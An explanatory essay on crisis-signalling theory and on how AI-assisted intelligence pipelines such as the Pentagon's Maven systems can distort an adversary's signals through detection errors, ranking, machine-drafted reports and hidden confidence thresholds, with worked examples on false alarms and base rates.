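# How automated intelligence analysis can distort an adversary's crisis signals

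## What is a crisis signal, and how is it misread?

In an international crisis, governments try to tell each other what they will fight for and where they will stop. They use speeches, private letters and troop movements, and sometimes they deliberately leave troops in place. Political scientists call these acts and statements signals when a state intends them to tell another state something about its intentions or its resolve, which is how much loss and risk it will accept to get its way. Intelligence agencies gather signals along with much other material, and software now does part of the gathering, sorting and summarising. That software can change a signal before it reaches the leader who has to respond. Signals were misread long before the software existed, though, and the theory of how they work comes mostly from the Cold War and the decades just after it.

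At 11:41 p.m. on October 24, 1973, the Nixon administration put American military commands around the world on DEFCON 3, the middle step of the five-step scale of US military readiness. The Yom Kippur War was in its third week. Israel had broken a ceasefire that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had just agreed in Moscow, and its troops were encircling an Egyptian army. The Soviet Union had alerted forces, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had threatened to impose the ceasefire alone if Washington would not join him. The Americans meant their alert to show resolve, but it could also have been read as preparation for an attack, a precaution in a confused situation, or an attempt by Nixon to draw attention away from Watergate.

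*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) recounts that the DEFCON 3 alert perplexed Brezhnev and the Politburo, who saw nothing that had provoked it. Many Soviet leaders attributed it to Watergate, and others underestimated how serious it was. The Politburo would probably have mobilised more forces in response if Brezhnev had not personally opposed escalation. Katagiri and Min credit private communication with ending the standoff. Although the alert was worldwide and the press reported it within a day, it failed to convey what its senders intended.

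### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to a profile of Jervis, *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, states can send signals of their intentions "on the cheap", while indices are evidence about expected behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of what the state is, for the state to fake. A diplomatic note is a signal, since a government can write the same note whether it is bent on war or dreads it. The number of armoured divisions in garrison along a border is closer to an index, since divisions take years and a lot of money to build and are hard to hide.

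States produce indices all the time, whether or not they mean to, including some they would rather hide. What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of how the world works. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of riots and strikes inside a rival state. An official who believes that shaky governments start wars to distract their publics will treat the unrest as an index of coming aggression. The official will also consider it reliable, because hardly any government would stage riots against itself to mislead foreigners. A colleague who does not hold that theory will not see the unrest as a sign of aggression. Similarly, the Soviet leaders who attributed the 1973 alert to Watergate read an American signal as an index of Nixon's domestic position.

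### Tying hands and sinking costs

If a bluffing state can make the same threats as a state that will fight, the state that will fight needs another way to set itself apart. The usual answer is a costly signal, one that a bluffing state would find too expensive or too risky to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. The first is tying hands, where a leader does something that will hurt them only if they later back down, typically by making a public commitment that domestic audiences would punish them for abandoning. The second is sinking costs, where a leader spends money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens next.

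President Kennedy's television address of July 25, 1961 is an example of hand-tying. Kennedy told the American public that the Soviet Union was trying to cut off Western access to West Berlin, spoke of the danger of nuclear war and discussed fallout shelters. After that, it would have been very hard for him to give up the city quietly. Calling up reservists without saying anything would have been closer to a sunk cost.

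The difference affects the risk of war. Suppose a government would lose nothing by conceding a dispute and 5 units by fighting over it, so it will concede. If it first spends 3 units on a mobilisation, it loses 3 by conceding and 8 by fighting. Fighting is still 5 units worse, so it will still concede if challenged. If it instead makes a public pledge, with a penalty of 7 for breaking it, it loses 7 by conceding and 5 by fighting, so it will fight. The mobilisation can show how much the government cares, but it does not change what the government will do. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands, as the pledge does, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war.

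Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once, and that scholars who looked only at the money spent were too quick to dismiss mobilisation as a signal. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even a private threat that requires no sacrifice to make can be informative, because a threat over one issue may wreck relations on many others. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so the threat is some evidence that the state does care.

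There is decent evidence that politicians respond to costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both kinds of signal affected how resolute they judged a state to be. But the respondents differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences tracked their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. A sender has much less control over who reads a signal than over how costly it is.

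### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Restraint means holding back or pulling back in a crisis, often to show that one does not want war. It faces a problem that displays of resolve mostly avoid, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the classic account of it. With no authority above states to protect them, the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Two governments that both want to be left alone can each mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. Jervis argued that this security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over offence and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. The second condition can be hard to meet because much military equipment serves both purposes.

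A government in this position may want to reassure its opponent. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses a formal model to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In a simplified version of the model, let *r* be the risk a state runs by making a gesture, such as pulling a brigade out of a forward position. Let *T* be the greatest risk a trustworthy state would accept for the chance of cooperation, and *U* the greatest risk an untrustworthy state would accept to pass for trustworthy. The gesture distinguishes the two only if *U* < *r* ≤ *T*. If the risk is lower, an untrustworthy state would make the same gesture, and if it is higher, even a trustworthy state would not make it. No gesture can distinguish them if *U* is at least as large as *T*.

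Being disbelieved does more harm to a state signalling restraint than to one signalling resolve. A state that mobilises still has its mobilised troops if its opponent doesn't believe the signal, but a state that withdraws has given up ground, and its opponent may take the withdrawal for weakness. Restraint also has too many competing explanations. For example, a column that halts forty kilometres short of a border may be signalling restraint or may be short of fuel.

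Scholars have long disagreed about how pessimistic to be about this. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, expect competition even between states that mean no harm. Their critics reply that a rational, benign state should always be able to find a gesture that is costly enough to be believed but safe enough to send, even when trust starts out low. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This gives the optimists only limited support, because players in a laboratory game at least know that a move has occurred and what it cost, while a government in a crisis must first notice the gesture and then agree internally on what it was.

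### How people misread signals without any software

Expectations cause much of the misreading. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that an observer's existing theory influences how they interpret data more when the data are ambiguous and when they are more confident in the theory. Crisis evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so two competent officials with different expectations can watch the same event and disagree more than before, each with a reasonable argument.

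Something like that happened in the Carter administration, one of three cases for which Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. (The other two are Reagan's second term and Britain before the Second World War.) When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, already believed that Moscow had an expansionist grand design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives, and he held that view long afterwards. Only Carter changed his mind, partly because of the size of the invasion and partly because he felt Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they had reached in Vienna that June. The three men interpreted the invasion differently even though it was about as serious a commitment as a state can make.

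Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's long-term intentions. They might rely on costly behaviour, such as interventions and treaties, or on changes in military strength. Or they might attend selectively, with leaders trusting vivid personal evidence that fits their own theories, and intelligence agencies trusting whatever they are best at measuring. The documents fit selective attention best. Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into counting weapons, because weapons can be counted, and then inferred intentions from the counts. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, conceded that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them."

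The end of the Cold War is the case most relevant to signals of restraint. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted lopsided cuts in intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In 1988 he announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan in February, proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary that summer, and announced unilateral cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe in December. Under the theory of costly signals, these steps were the strongest kind of reassurance. Ronald Reagan and George Shultz, the secretary of state, had revised their view of Soviet objectives by the middle of 1988, persuaded partly by Gorbachev's actions and partly by their meetings with him and the Soviet foreign minister. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until 1987, never changed his mind. The US intelligence community did not revise its view in its coordinated estimates until mid-1989. It had treated Gorbachev's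 initiatives as tactics to buy time to rebuild Soviet strength. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, an estimate still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Personal impressions and weapons counts can both mislead, in either direction, so leaders can't simply trust their instincts and ignore the counts. Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." The British chiefs of staff, who relied on weapons counts, also judged badly when they estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Neither group reliably corrected the other's mistakes.

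Yarhi-Milo's evidence is limited here because it concerns long-term intentions rather than the hour-by-hour reading of a crisis, all the observers are officials of Western democracies, and she does not try to establish who was right. But her finding is still relevant, because it links an organisation's view of an adversary to the information it is built to collect.

Katagiri and Min studied the struggle over Berlin from 1958 to 1963, during which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice issued ultimatums over the Western presence in the city. They asked which Soviet signals changed minds in the White House, using more than 18,000 declassified documents. Nearly 4,000 State Department telegrams recorded what Soviet officials said in private. For public statements, they used about 10,700 items from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a CIA unit that translated foreign broadcasts and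 press releases. Some 3,700 internal White House papers showed how American officials interpreted the signals. To track actions as well as words, they identified 91 hostile events in *New York Times* coverage, 81 of which were detentions or delays of military convoys and transports.

Katagiri and Min split the documents into 300-word segments, hand-coded about 1,900 of them for willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They then checked, week by week, whether threats and hostile acts went together with more White House papers expressing concern about Soviet resolve.

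Costly-signal theory predicts that public threats should weigh more than private ones, because only public threats make it hard for a leader to back down. Katagiri and Min, however, found that private statements had more influence than public ones, and that actions had the most. Their April 2018 draft includes models that count only senior officials' statements. In those models, one more hostile act was associated with a long-run rise of roughly 12 to 15 percent in White House papers expressing worry, and one more private threat with a rise of 5 to 8 percent. The estimate for public threats was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

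Their explanation is noise, meaning false or irrelevant information that hides the signal. Unlike a private message, which has one addressee, a public speech addresses allies, rivals and the home audience at once. As a result, the public record points in many directions, and it is also very large. Attention was scarce too. Of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin, and two of those dealt with nothing else. In the models, each private threat from a senior Soviet official produced at most about a fifth of a worried memo, whereas one might naively expect about one.

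The study has three limitations. Its method treats events that occur close together in time as cause and effect. The five most dangerous months of 1961 contained too few weeks for a separate statistical test. The study also measured only threats, so it cannot show whether a private assurance would have got through to leaders as well as a private threat did. Still, it is consistent with Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give weight to private statements that theorists call "cheap talk". It also found that most of what a state says to its opponent leaves little trace among the opponent's leaders, even when the opponent has collected all of it. Yarhi-Milo's cases do not measure this.

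### False alarms and misses

Warning analysts distinguish false alarms, where they warn of an opponent who is preparing nothing, from misses, where they fail to warn of one who is preparing something. Washington had a false alarm in 1979, when reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused near-panic until officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. Pearl Harbor is the textbook miss, and Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study made it intelligence agencies' standard example of a signal lost in noise.

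With evidence of a given quality, an agency can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it warns on thinner evidence, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and how many more depends heavily on how rare attacks are. "Miss" and "false alarm" also refer only to threats. If an agency fails to notice an opponent pulling back, that does not count as a miss, because the opponent was not preparing an attack.

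In nearly all of these cases, the evidence reached people who could argue about it. Vance and Brzezinski disagreed about an invasion that both knew had taken place. Reagan and Shultz could set the intelligence estimates aside because they had met Gorbachev in person. Embassies, translators and overworked staff also filtered the evidence, but a superior could ask them what they had left out. What changes when software selects the evidence before anyone interprets it?

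## Where does AI sit between the sensor and the leader?

The intelligence pipeline runs from a satellite image or an intercepted call to the report a leader reads, and software now does part of the selecting at every stage. Most details are secret, but officials' speeches, companies' posted demonstrations and the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the Pentagon's Project Maven make it possible to follow one imaginary observation through the American version. Suppose that four launchers and eight support trucks leave a missile base before dawn during a crisis.

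### From the missile base to the briefing

Someone first has to point a sensor at the base, because later stages can't recover the vehicles' departure if no sensor observed it. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the government, helps choose where to point satellites. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech he gave as the agency's director, said that a simpler software interface had cut the time needed to create a request from 60 minutes to five.

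If a satellite does catch them, the image is added to a collection too large for any staff to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

A computer vision model usually processes the images first. It has been trained on old images in which analysts marked objects, and it detects similar objects in new ones. It draws a box around each object, names it and attaches a confidence score, which estimates how likely the detection is to be correct. Detections that score too low normally go no further. The task is hard because the objects are tiny. Whitworth said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* that a traveller's face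 fills about 80 percent of the picture at an airport camera, while NGA looks for things that fill a minute fraction of one percent, often in places where someone is trying to hide them.

Suppose the model finds nine of the twelve vehicles, because trees hide the other three, and labels six of the nine as launchers. An analyst sees nine boxes marked on the image and can confirm or reject each one. To find the other three, the analyst has to search the rest of the image unaided, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The model also does not mark anything its trainers gave it no label for.

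The next stage is fusion, where software puts the detections on a map with radar tracks, intercepted communications, drone video and other material. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Language software may already have translated and condensed the intercepts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that his analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. That is a strong case for fusion, but a tidy map can hide how thin the evidence is, since three symbols near the missile base might all trace back to one intercept. The map also reproduces any outdated information in its sources. Old US intelligence maps, for instance, seem to have contributed to the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

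Ranking comes next. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance. An item ranked fortieth is still available, but in a crisis probably no one will read it. Attention was already scarce in Kennedy's White House, where the staff had far less material to sort.

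Software can then draft the report. In June 2025 Whitworth disclosed that NGA was circulating intelligence products that no person had touched, each in a template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the template shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product or did both. Whitworth said combatant commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know this so they could ask further questions.

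The label is a sensible precaution that tells a leader how the report was produced, but it doesn't show what information was lost. In the imaginary case, the leader reads that six launchers have left the base, when there were only four and most of the convoy was trucks. An analyst with time and a reason to doubt the count could still open the original image and notice the error.

Fewer people now work between the sensor and the leader than in the past. In 2003, the US cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq had more than 2,000 staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with about 20 people using Maven. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says that people took part at six points in the decision cycle she studied. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another a person was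 becoming a supervisor. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns the choice of targets, where a commander still made the final decision to strike. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's "Accept. Accept. Accept." as a description of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm.

### The American programmes

"Maven" refers to two related systems. NGA Maven analyses images and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is a wider platform that combines NGA Maven's detections with other data, from readiness reports to social media posts (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025). Both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could help watch drone footage. Google worked on the project but gave up its contract after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir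 became the main partner.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. In August 2024 Whitworth said the system had begun to slow down as users multiplied, because it still had the computing power of 2017 (ExecutiveGov, 2025). By May 2025 NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS gives a similar 2025 figure for the Maven Smart System and estimates that it now has roughly 80,000 users, but that estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

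On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Every US combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the targets already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Many commanders therefore see the software's interpretation at the same time as the image.

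The best-known figures on Maven come from the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, and Maven helped find and rank them. These figures show how quickly the system can turn data into strikes, but not how well it can interpret an opponent who has not yet decided to fight.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became available in this system in late 2024, when Palantir began offering Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, or set up assistants that draw on the command's own data. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors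 to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The model that summarises an opponent's movements can therefore change mid-year for reasons unrelated to its performance.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 puts pressure on commands to adopt such tools. Military exercises that do not incorporate AI become subject to review by programme cost directors, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. That gives units a reason to use the software in every exercise. After a few years, some staffs may have little practice at working through a crisis without it.

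### NATO, China and the companies that sell warning

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A Maven feature helps officials decide what they may release to allies and then sends it automatically. Faster sharing is useful in a crisis, but if an ally checks an American warning using similar software and some of the same data, the ally's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

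Less is public about China's systems, and much of what is public describes plans. The Chinese military has StarSee, a decision-support system that combines intelligence with a picture of the current situation to assist commanders. Such systems summarise, forecast or recommend but leave the decision to a person. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, highlights requests for systems that would use open sources to support strategic decisions and for systems that would support targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but it may never receive systems that work.

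Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 report from a threat intelligence company, judges that China's PLA has also "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. It describes Chinese tools that can reportedly write intelligence products, answer questions and support early warning. According to Defense One (2025), U-Tenet, a smaller Chinese firm, has a product named Tianji for operational planning and intelligence analysis, and another, Tianwang, that merges data from many sources in real time. In April 2026, Chinese aerospace researchers presented the Air Target Agent System, in which several language-model agents work together on satellite surveillance, according to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). These reports do not establish what a Chinese leader would see in a crisis.

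Private Chinese firms are easier to observe because they advertise. MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI on satellite images, flight data and ship data to track US forces. Before the Iran war, images credited to the firm showed two American carrier groups heading to the Middle East and listed the numbers and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* found that some of the firm's pictures appeared to come from Western providers. An American analyst who follows such firms believes MizarVision also buys images from China's Jilin satellites. The company holds a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers, though it is not part of the PLA.

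Jing'an Technology, also of Hangzhou, makes bolder claims. It said it had tracked more than 100 US warships over a few days in early 2026. It also posted, and later deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers. US officials and former analysts doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate such communications. Some also point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, caught Beijing off guard, although MizarVision claims to have followed the build-up for months.

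Even if the claims are inflated, these companies matter for signalling. Washington may send a carrier as a limited show of resolve, and Chinese officials can now read about it in a feed from a company whose business is "exposing" American movements. Such a company has a commercial reason to make each movement look important.

American firms also sell early warning. Rhombus Power, whose software reportedly forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, has explored supplying Taiwan with early warning of Chinese military activity. Governments without an agency like NGA could buy part of the pipeline this way, but they would have limited means to check what the vendor left out.

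### How accurate is it?

Few accuracy figures are public, and those that exist are old. In December 2017 Project Maven sent its first working algorithm to the Middle East to identify objects in video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, it was about 80 percent accurate on people, vehicles and types of building. Manson describes worse results in the early trials in Somalia. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and the operators soon stopped using it. After they resumed using it with a contractor's help, it once detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but Kraus notes that more than half of its detections were wrong.

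The two figures come from different deployments, but both could be true of a single model. If a model finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws 100 boxes around rocks and sheds, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or about 56 percent, are wrong. A commander given a single "accuracy" figure without a definition can't tell how many vehicles the model missed or how many of its detections are wrong.

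The most detailed comparison of Maven with people is from early 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, using various kinds of imagery, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30 percent, according to an account of Bloomberg's figures on Nordot. Identifying tanks is a narrow test, and computer vision has improved a good deal since, so these numbers are a poor guide to how Maven performs in late 2026. The drop in snow still matters because a crisis may arise in weather or terrain that the training images covered poorly.

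Most of what NGA now publishes is about speed. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said the best way to judge a year's progress was to measure how quickly the models run, and that their delay had improved by 80 percent in a year. In his May 2025 speech, he announced that the agency had accredited two models but gave no accuracy score for either. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA promises "high accuracy" without giving a number. The agency may have good reasons for secrecy, since a published error rate would help opponents decide where to hide. No comparable figures are public for the language models in Maven, for StarSee, or for the products of MizarVision and Rhombus Power.

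### From finding targets to judging intentions

Most of these systems were first built to find targets. A target-finding model identifies an object and its location, and someone can later check the answer against a better image or a site visit. Judging intentions means working out why the launchers left and what their government will do next. Often nobody can check those conclusions until the crisis is over, and sometimes not even then.

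Whitworth similarly distinguished between two of NGA's missions. He told The Cipher Brief that in targeting, the agency looks for something distinct, such as a combatant among non-combatants, while in warning, it looks for something "different from the baseline that we've seen over the past." He also said NGA was trying to apply its best AI practices from targeting to warning.

Detections can move across in the same way. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. In the imaginary case, the six boxes labelled "launcher" become that morning's count for the base. Software compares the count with the usual number and flags the difference. A language model then combines the flag with other reports and drafts a sentence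 about possible preparations for an attack. The two trucks that the detector mistook for launchers are now part of the evidence for an intention, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that they were misidentified.

The agencies Yarhi-Milo studied inferred intentions from weapons counts long before they had automated detection software. The software makes counting much cheaper and faster without making the inference any sounder, and a count that arrives every few minutes may look more authoritative than one that arrived every few months.

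Some systems are used to anticipate what people will do. *Raven Sentry*, a US Army War College article, describes a tool of the same name that US analysts in Afghanistan used to predict where attacks would take place. In Ukraine, Maven took in social media posts, which the Americans used partly to judge whether local people were turning towards Russia or losing the will to fight. That is closer to reading resolve, although the posts came from the public and not from the leaders who would decide. NGA is cautious about going much further. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms have a limited ability to interpret context, and cites an agency official who says their role is to save analysts time and narrow uncertainty.

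### Nuclear early warning

As of November 2026, US nuclear early-warning systems do not automate the judgment of intentions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the data and assess whether there is a threat. Much less is public about how Russia and China divide this work between machines and people.

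More automation is on the way. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and flag connections that analysts might miss. Agahi sees benefits in such tools, such as catching a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes it for an attack. But she argues that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat. Northrop's software would leave that judgement to the operators, but it would influence which tracks they see.

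## What does a hidden confidence threshold do to a warning?

An analyst usually sees a missile track or a vehicle only if its confidence score is above a cut-off, called the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, a vehicle that scores 0.71 appears on the map and one that scores 0.69 does not. If the map shows only labels, the vehicle that scored 0.71 looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

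Suppose the detector at the imaginary missile base gave the six vehicles it labelled as launchers scores of 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.66 and 0.62. The map would show six launchers with a threshold of 0.60, but four, the correct number, with a threshold of 0.70. An opponent who sent out four launchers as a limited warning could therefore appear to have sent six, because of a setting that neither government's leaders know about.

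Little is public about who sets the thresholds in military systems. In ordinary machine learning, developers run the model on test data with known answers, then choose a default threshold that gives an acceptable mix of errors. The unit that uses the software may be able to change that default later. Its staff have a reason to raise the threshold when they are dealing with many false detections, and to lower it when they have just missed something. A leader several steps further along the reporting chain is unlikely to hear about either change.

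Missed signs also accumulate when a pipeline has several thresholds, such as one for detecting objects, another for flagging unusual activity and another for deciding which reports go near the top of the list. If three stages each let through 90 percent of the real signs that reach them, and their errors are unrelated, only about 73 percent get through all three.

### The trade between false alarms and misses

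Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes what happens when someone moves a threshold. Take a system that scores each week for signs that an opponent is preparing for war, and call the threshold *t*. Two numbers describe its performance:

*H*(*t*) = the share of weeks with real preparations that score *t* or more (the hit rate)

*F*(*t*) = the share of quiet weeks that score *t* or more (the false-alarm rate)

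Lowering *t* lets more weeks pass the threshold, so *H* and *F* can rise but never fall. Plotting *H* against *F* for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A system that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, because it is as likely to flag a week without real preparations as a week with them. A good system's curve bends towards the top left corner, where hits are common and false alarms are rare.

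Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Improving that trade-off takes better sensors, data or models. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that a new version catches more attacks when it has only lowered the threshold. A buyer also needs the false-alarm rate to know whether the system has improved.

The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that preparations are under way, given the evidence. If a false alarm costs *C* and a miss costs *M*, warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. It makes sense to warn when

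*p* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The right threshold for a warning is a probability of 1 percent if a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 20 percent if it would be only four times as bad.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either warn a leader of an attack or wait to learn more. The analyst's choice depends on the probabilities, the consequences of wrongly warning or wrongly waiting, the time a response would need, and what the analyst thinks the leader prefers. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* offers a more general method for finding the best warning threshold and discusses applying it to terrorism.

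Such methods need someone to state how harmful each kind of error would be, which is hard in a crisis. A false alarm may lead to a few hours of overtime or to a mobilisation that the opponent matches. An engineer who accepts a default threshold is making a judgement about that harm, probably without realising it, while an analyst who hesitates over a warning at least knows there is a choice to make.

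### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose war preparations are under way in one week out of 1,000 (the base rate). With a low confidence threshold, the system catches 95 percent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet weeks. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms to 0.2 percent of quiet weeks, but the system then catches 80 percent of real preparations.

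Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real. With *b* as the base rate:

P(preparations, given an alert) = *Hb* / [*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)]

This is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5 percent, for the loose setting and about 29 percent for the strict one. The reason is easier to see with whole numbers. Out of 100,000 such weeks, 100 would contain real preparations and 99,900 would be quiet.

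| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real preparations caught, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms in 99,900 quiet weeks | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 4.5 percent | about 29 percent |
| Chance of preparations in a week with no alert | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |

The leader sees the same alert whether the threshold is strict or loose. If the staff loosen it without telling anyone, a leader who has learned to treat an alert as roughly a 30% chance of danger will overestimate the danger by a factor of about six. The threshold also changes the meaning of a week without an alert, when preparations are about four times as likely under the strict setting as under the loose one.

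Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 15 more real cases but also produces about 1,800 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 120 times as harmful as a false alarm. A government could reasonably choose either setting, but its leaders should know which one they have.

In a crisis the base rate is higher. If the chance of real preparations rises to one week in 20, an alert from the loose system means about a 71 percent chance of danger. But crises also produce more harmless activity that looks dangerous, such as precautionary military alerts, exercises and dispersals. If the false-alarm rate also rises to 20 percent, the chance that an alert signals real danger drops back to 20 percent. What an alert means can therefore change greatly within days, even if the software and its threshold stay the same.

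The example also assumes that somebody knows *H* and *F*, but there are few real cases to measure them on. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, list early warning of war preparations among the proposed military uses of AI. They point out that data on rare events such as uprisings run to hundreds of cases at most, far fewer than weather forecasters have. A company can test a warning system on thousands of quiet weeks and still have almost no cases for testing its hit rate.

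### When warnings dull the response

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that making a warning system more sensitive partly defeats its purpose, because the extra false alarms make officials respond less to the next warning. They remember the warnings that came to nothing and what the unnecessary precautions cost.

In an extreme case in July 2012, three intruders, one of them an 82-year-old nun, set off an alarm as they broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Security officers ignored the alarm because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month.

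In the worked example, if officials act on nine in ten alerts from the strict system, they will respond to 72 percent of real preparations. If repeated false alarms lead them to act on only half of the loose system's alerts, they will respond to 47.5 percent, even though the loose system detects more. It keeps its advantage only if officials act on its alerts at least 84 percent as often as on the strict system's.

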